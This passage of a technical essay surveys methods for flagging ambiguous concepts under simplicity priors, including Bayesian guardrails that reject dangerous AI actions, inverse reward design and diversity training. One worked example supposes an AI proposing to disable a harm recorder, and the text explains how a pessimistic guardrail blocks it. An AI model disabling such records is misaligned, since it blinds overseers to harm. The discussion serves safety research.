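The extra margin protects against misleading data. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong and the first red square is mislabelled 1. The odds in favor of colour rise by a factor of 49, and shape's weight falls to about 0.00002, too low even for α = 0.00005. The learner then stops asking about red squares. Since it updates only on the demonstrator's choices, it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. With α just under 0.00001, the learner would still consider shape after one wrong label, but not after two in a row.

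A lower α means more hypotheses, and any one of them can prompt a question by disagreeing with the rest. If the leading hypothesis has half the total weight, the rule can keep at most about 70 hypotheses at α = 0.01 and about 1,400 at α = 0.0005. (Each one it keeps raises the running total by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and the total can't exceed 1.)

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the learner asks less and less often. They bound the expected sum of its cubed probabilities of asking, but the bound grows as 1/α³, so a tenfold cut in α makes it a thousand times larger. For two labels, a true concept 10 bits behind and α = 0.0005, the bound is about 4 × 10^14. With noise-free labels, however, a single question about a red square would resolve the ambiguity.

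In their toy example, the learner did much better than the bound. It took over restaurant recommendations for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million models of how the demonstrator chose. With α = 10^−14, it asked for help an average of 487 times over 32,768 steps, and roughly 12,300 of those steps would have involved a client's request. No client quit in any of 20 runs. However, these models disagree about ordinary requests, so the learner soon gets evidence that separates them, whereas with confounded concepts it has to wait for a conflict input.

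The rule can also be less sensitive than an ordinary average because it ranks hypotheses one at a time. In the earlier case of 64 shape functions, each 10 bits behind a single colour function, the model average flags the red square at a 5% threshold. With α = 0.01, the rule drops all 64 shape functions, so the learner doesn't ask about the square. Grouping the functions into concepts first would avoid this. In a network with continuous parameters, no single setting has any weight, so some grouping is necessary.

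According to Cohen and colleagues, the main weaknesses are that the true hypothesis must be among the candidates and that someone has to choose a suitable α. Choosing α requires estimating the true concept's prior weight, and existing measurements of network priors are too rough to estimate it to within a few bits. Underestimating the weight is the safer mistake, since it makes the learner ask more questions rather than fail to ask.

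### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the same rule to a guardrail, a check that rejects an AI's proposed action if it seems too dangerous. They compare the theories in a posterior to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. If the right member is outvoted, the average prediction of harm will be too low. Using the most pessimistic member's prediction avoids this, provided the committee excludes members with very implausible theories.

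The guardrail keeps the theories that pass the relative-weight rule and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ this maximum is never lower than the true theory's prediction. The paper also proves a simpler bound for independent samples from a fixed distribution, but unlike the relative-weight bound, it requires every theory to predict different observations, so it doesn't cover perfectly confounded concepts.

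One of the paper's examples is a confounded pair of theories, the first about whether harm has occurred and the second about whether harm has been recorded. While the recording system works, both predict the same data, so their odds stay at the prior odds. Suppose the second theory is 10 bits simpler, and an AI proposes to disable the recorder, which is harmful only under the first theory. The model-averaged probability of harm is 0.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the action. With α = 0.0005, the probability under the most pessimistic kept theory is 100%, so the guardrail rejects the action. The rejection has to come before the recorder first fails, because afterwards its false records would count as evidence for the second theory.

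Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions. The rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits, and a reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the episode. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as a guardrail based on the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. All 1,024 possible strings started out equally probable, so the experiment didn't test the case most relevant here, in which a wrong theory starts out much more probable than the right one because it is simpler.

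### What the Scientist AI guarantees

Scientist AI is a system, proposed in 2025, that averages over theories under a simplicity prior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory of the system's main component, a predictor trained to approximate the posterior probability of statements in natural language.

They define "epistemic caution" by comparing the predictor with the exact posterior. At a tolerance of 10%, for example, the predictor fails if it gives an answer more than 95% probability when the posterior gives it less than 90%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training if the predictor converges to the posterior. This addresses approximation error but not a one-sided prior. If the posterior gives colour 99.9%, a predictor that also reports 99.9% is perfectly cautious by this definition.

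To handle ambiguous meanings, the 2026 paper separately assumes that the predictor won't confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically rule it out. The supporting argument is that a divergent hidden meaning would need a longer description and would fit badly with paraphrases, translations and contradictions elsewhere in the data. This is plausible for words that people use in many contexts, because varied data separate the possible meanings. If two readings fit all the data equally well, only the description-length argument still applies, and it favors the simpler reading whether or not people intended it. The paper presents the assumption as a premise to test, and its theorems don't establish whether the posterior itself identifies a given hazard.

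The guardrail in this design may still be more sensitive than a fixed threshold. It withholds an answer if answering would raise the predicted log-odds of harm too far above those of staying silent. Suppose silence has a one-in-a-million risk of harm, and the answer is harmful only on a reading 10 bits behind the leading one. The predicted risk of answering is only 0.1%, but that is a thousand times the risk of silence, an increase of 10 bits in the log-odds. If the guardrail allowed an increase of 5 bits, it could block answers that are harmful only on readings up to about 15 bits behind.

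### Reporting a range over many priors

Another approach uses many priors where the data can't correct a single one. The method in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, by the econometricians Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa, keeps an ordinary prior for whatever the data can identify and uses every prior consistent with the stated assumptions for the rest. *Partially identified heteroskedastic SVARs* (2024) applies this method to economic data and reports the range of posterior means that these priors produce.

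In the running example, the data can identify the rate of label noise but not whether the concept is colour or shape. The learner draws noise rates from their posterior. For each draw, it works out the lowest and highest probability of label 1 that either concept allows, then averages the lows and the highs separately. If the noise rate averages 2%, the red square's probability of label 1 ranges from 2% to 98%. A red circle gets exactly 98%, because the two concepts agree on its label. The complexity gap doesn't affect either result.

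A decision rule can use the range directly. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that the worst expected loss over all these priors equals the worst loss in each case, averaged over what the data identify. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 10 and a question has a loss of 1. At the red square, the worst expected loss from either label is 9.8, so the learner asks. At a red circle, the label 1 has an expected loss of 0.2, so the learner answers. An ordinary Bayesian with a 10-bit simplicity prior would expect a loss of about 0.21 from labelling the red square 1, and wouldn't ask.

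The range also shows how much of a confident conclusion comes from the prior. According to *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), in some economic applications the method showed that the prior had supplied much of the apparent information in the standard posterior. The method requires recalculating the bounds for every posterior draw. This is trivial for two concepts, but for a neural network it would mean searching each time for the functions that fit the data and give the most extreme answers.

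A related machine learning method uses no prior. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, keep every model whose likelihood is at least a set fraction of the best model's, and report the resulting set of predictions. Colour and shape have equal likelihoods, so both qualify whatever the fraction. In practice, Löhr and colleagues approximate the set with modified ensembles, and an ensemble in which every network has learned colour would still report a narrow range of predictions. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a principled and scalable way to construct such sets.

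### A flat prior over candidate goals

Inverse reward design treats the goal a designer wrote down as evidence about what the designer wanted. The system starts with a prior over possible true goals. A candidate becomes more probable if pursuing the written goal in the training environment would have scored well under that candidate. The system then plans cautiously, taking into account the candidates that remain plausible.

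*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava, but the training map has no lava, so the written goal doesn't handle lava properly. Any reward for lava would have led to the same results on that map, so the posterior over lava rewards is the same as the prior. When the test map contained lava, the robot avoided it. It also did so when it had no built-in lava detector and had to reason from raw observations.

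*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any prior that makes Bayesian inference feasible. The choice matters if the robot plans as *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes, by drawing sample goals from the posterior and then, for example, choosing the plan with the best worst-case reward. If the candidate goals are "lava is harmless" and "lava is terrible", 50 samples under a flat prior will almost certainly include both, and the robot will avoid lava. But if a simplicity prior puts "lava is harmless" 10 bits ahead, the chance that the samples include "lava is terrible" even once is only about 5%.

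The results of a flat prior depend on how someone divides up the candidate rules. With one colour rule and one shape rule, the red square gets an even split. With 24 slightly different colour rules and one shape rule, shape gets 4%, so a 5% threshold no longer flags the square as ambiguous. Caution about anything unfamiliar also has a drawback. A robot that has never seen gravel or lava would be equally cautious about both, because it has as little information about one as the other.

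### Training models to disagree

The methods so far assume that the learner already has both concepts among its hypotheses. Ordinary training may never find the second one. Diversity training tries to fix this by training several classifiers to fit the same labelled images while rewarding them for giving different answers on a second, unlabelled set. If that set contains red squares and blue circles, the classifiers can meet both requirements when one sorts by colour and another by shape. Their disagreement then flags the red square as ambiguous, and a few more labels can show which classifier people want.

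*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced a method called DivDis and tested it on versions of standard image and text datasets in which an unwanted cue predicted every label. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that its method, D-BAT, also works on such data. Ordinary training on that data used only the simplest feature, and methods designed for imperfect correlations did no better.

The choice of unlabelled images largely determines whether this works. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines a "spurious ratio", the share of examples on which an unwanted rule agrees with the true labels. If the intended concept is shape, colour has a spurious ratio of 1 in the training set. If the ratio is also 1 in the unlabelled set, sorting by shape creates no disagreement, so training doesn't favour a classifier that learns shape. If the unlabelled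 set includes red squares but no blue circles, the second classifier may learn "only red circles are 1", which still flags the red square but isn't the shape concept.

A flexible network could also disagree by giving the unlabelled images arbitrary labels. The same preference for simplicity that favoured colour over shape makes a sensible alternative more likely, since sorting by shape is a much simpler way to disagree about thousands of red squares than memorizing a label for each.

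In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) objects that DivDis and D-BAT need information about the test images, which may not be available in advance. His alternative uses only the training set. He trains a network, identifies the main directions in each of its weight matrices, then trains a new network that can't use those directions. He repeats this process, blocking a few more directions each round.

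He tried this on images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, where each half predicted the label perfectly. The first networks relied entirely on the digit, so swapping the digits reversed nearly every answer and swapping the photographs changed almost nothing. In later rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors on more than 60% of images. The method found a concept that ordinary training ignored, without using any conflict inputs. However, accuracy on ordinary test images fell, and every round required training another network to convergence.

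The method didn't carry over to larger networks. Ensembles trained this way were about as useful for a new image task as ordinary ensembles (30.4% accuracy against 29.8%). Yunis then penalized networks for representing images in similar ways internally, which raised accuracy to 35.7%. In language models, neither this penalty nor several others based on the models' outputs clearly improved results. He found that language models could satisfy the penalty on internal representations by changing those representations while behaving much as before. Disagreement can serve as a warning only if it appears in the answers to conflict inputs, which these larger experiments didn't measure.

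### Which concepts should count

The main objection to all these methods is the same as the objection to treating every labelling as equally probable, which is that everything is ambiguous without a preference for simplicity. If the set of priors in Giacomini and Kitagawa's method covers every function a flexible network can represent, the range is 0% to 100% for a new red circle as well as for the red square. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes the same problem with relative likelihood. As the cutoff falls towards zero, the set grows to include every possible prediction. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems for their guardrail, because a simple theory that fits all the data may still count harmless actions as harmful.

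The relative-weight rule deals with this by using a simplicity prior only to decide which hypotheses count. Suppose there are a million possible images of red circles. The rule "red things are 1, except this particular image" takes about 20 more bits to state than the plain colour rule, because picking out one image in a million takes about 20 bits. With α = 0.0005, the learner keeps hypotheses up to about 11 bits longer than the colour rule, so it keeps the shape rule, which is 10 bits longer, and excludes the rules with one-image exceptions. With α = 10^−7, it keeps those rules too and asks about every new red circle.

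So there is a usable range for α if the intended concept is much more probable than the arbitrary ones. If shape were 25 bits less probable than colour, any α low enough to include it would also include all the one-image exceptions, and the learner's questions about red squares would be hard to pick out from its questions about everything else.

Even within the usable range, asking first can be much less efficient than learning from mistakes. When the true concept is 10 bits behind, the log-loss bound limits a Bayesian learner's total excess loss to about 10 bits. Cohen and colleagues point out that their own bounds instead grow at least in proportion to 1/w. In the worst case, each answer eliminates only one hypothesis, so about a thousand equally weighted candidates could take about a thousand questions. At 40 bits, the excess loss is at most about 40 bits, but the number of questions could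 reach a trillion.

When the intended concept is too improbable compared with its rivals, some other source of information has to identify it. A person can put it on a short list of candidates, as inverse reward design allows, if someone thinks of it in time. Unlabelled images from the place where the system will work can also help by showing which disagreements between concepts will arise in practice. An exception that covers a single image hardly matters if that image never appears. But if the system will work in a warehouse full of red squares, it is worth asking whether the concept depends on colour or shape, whatever the prior odds.
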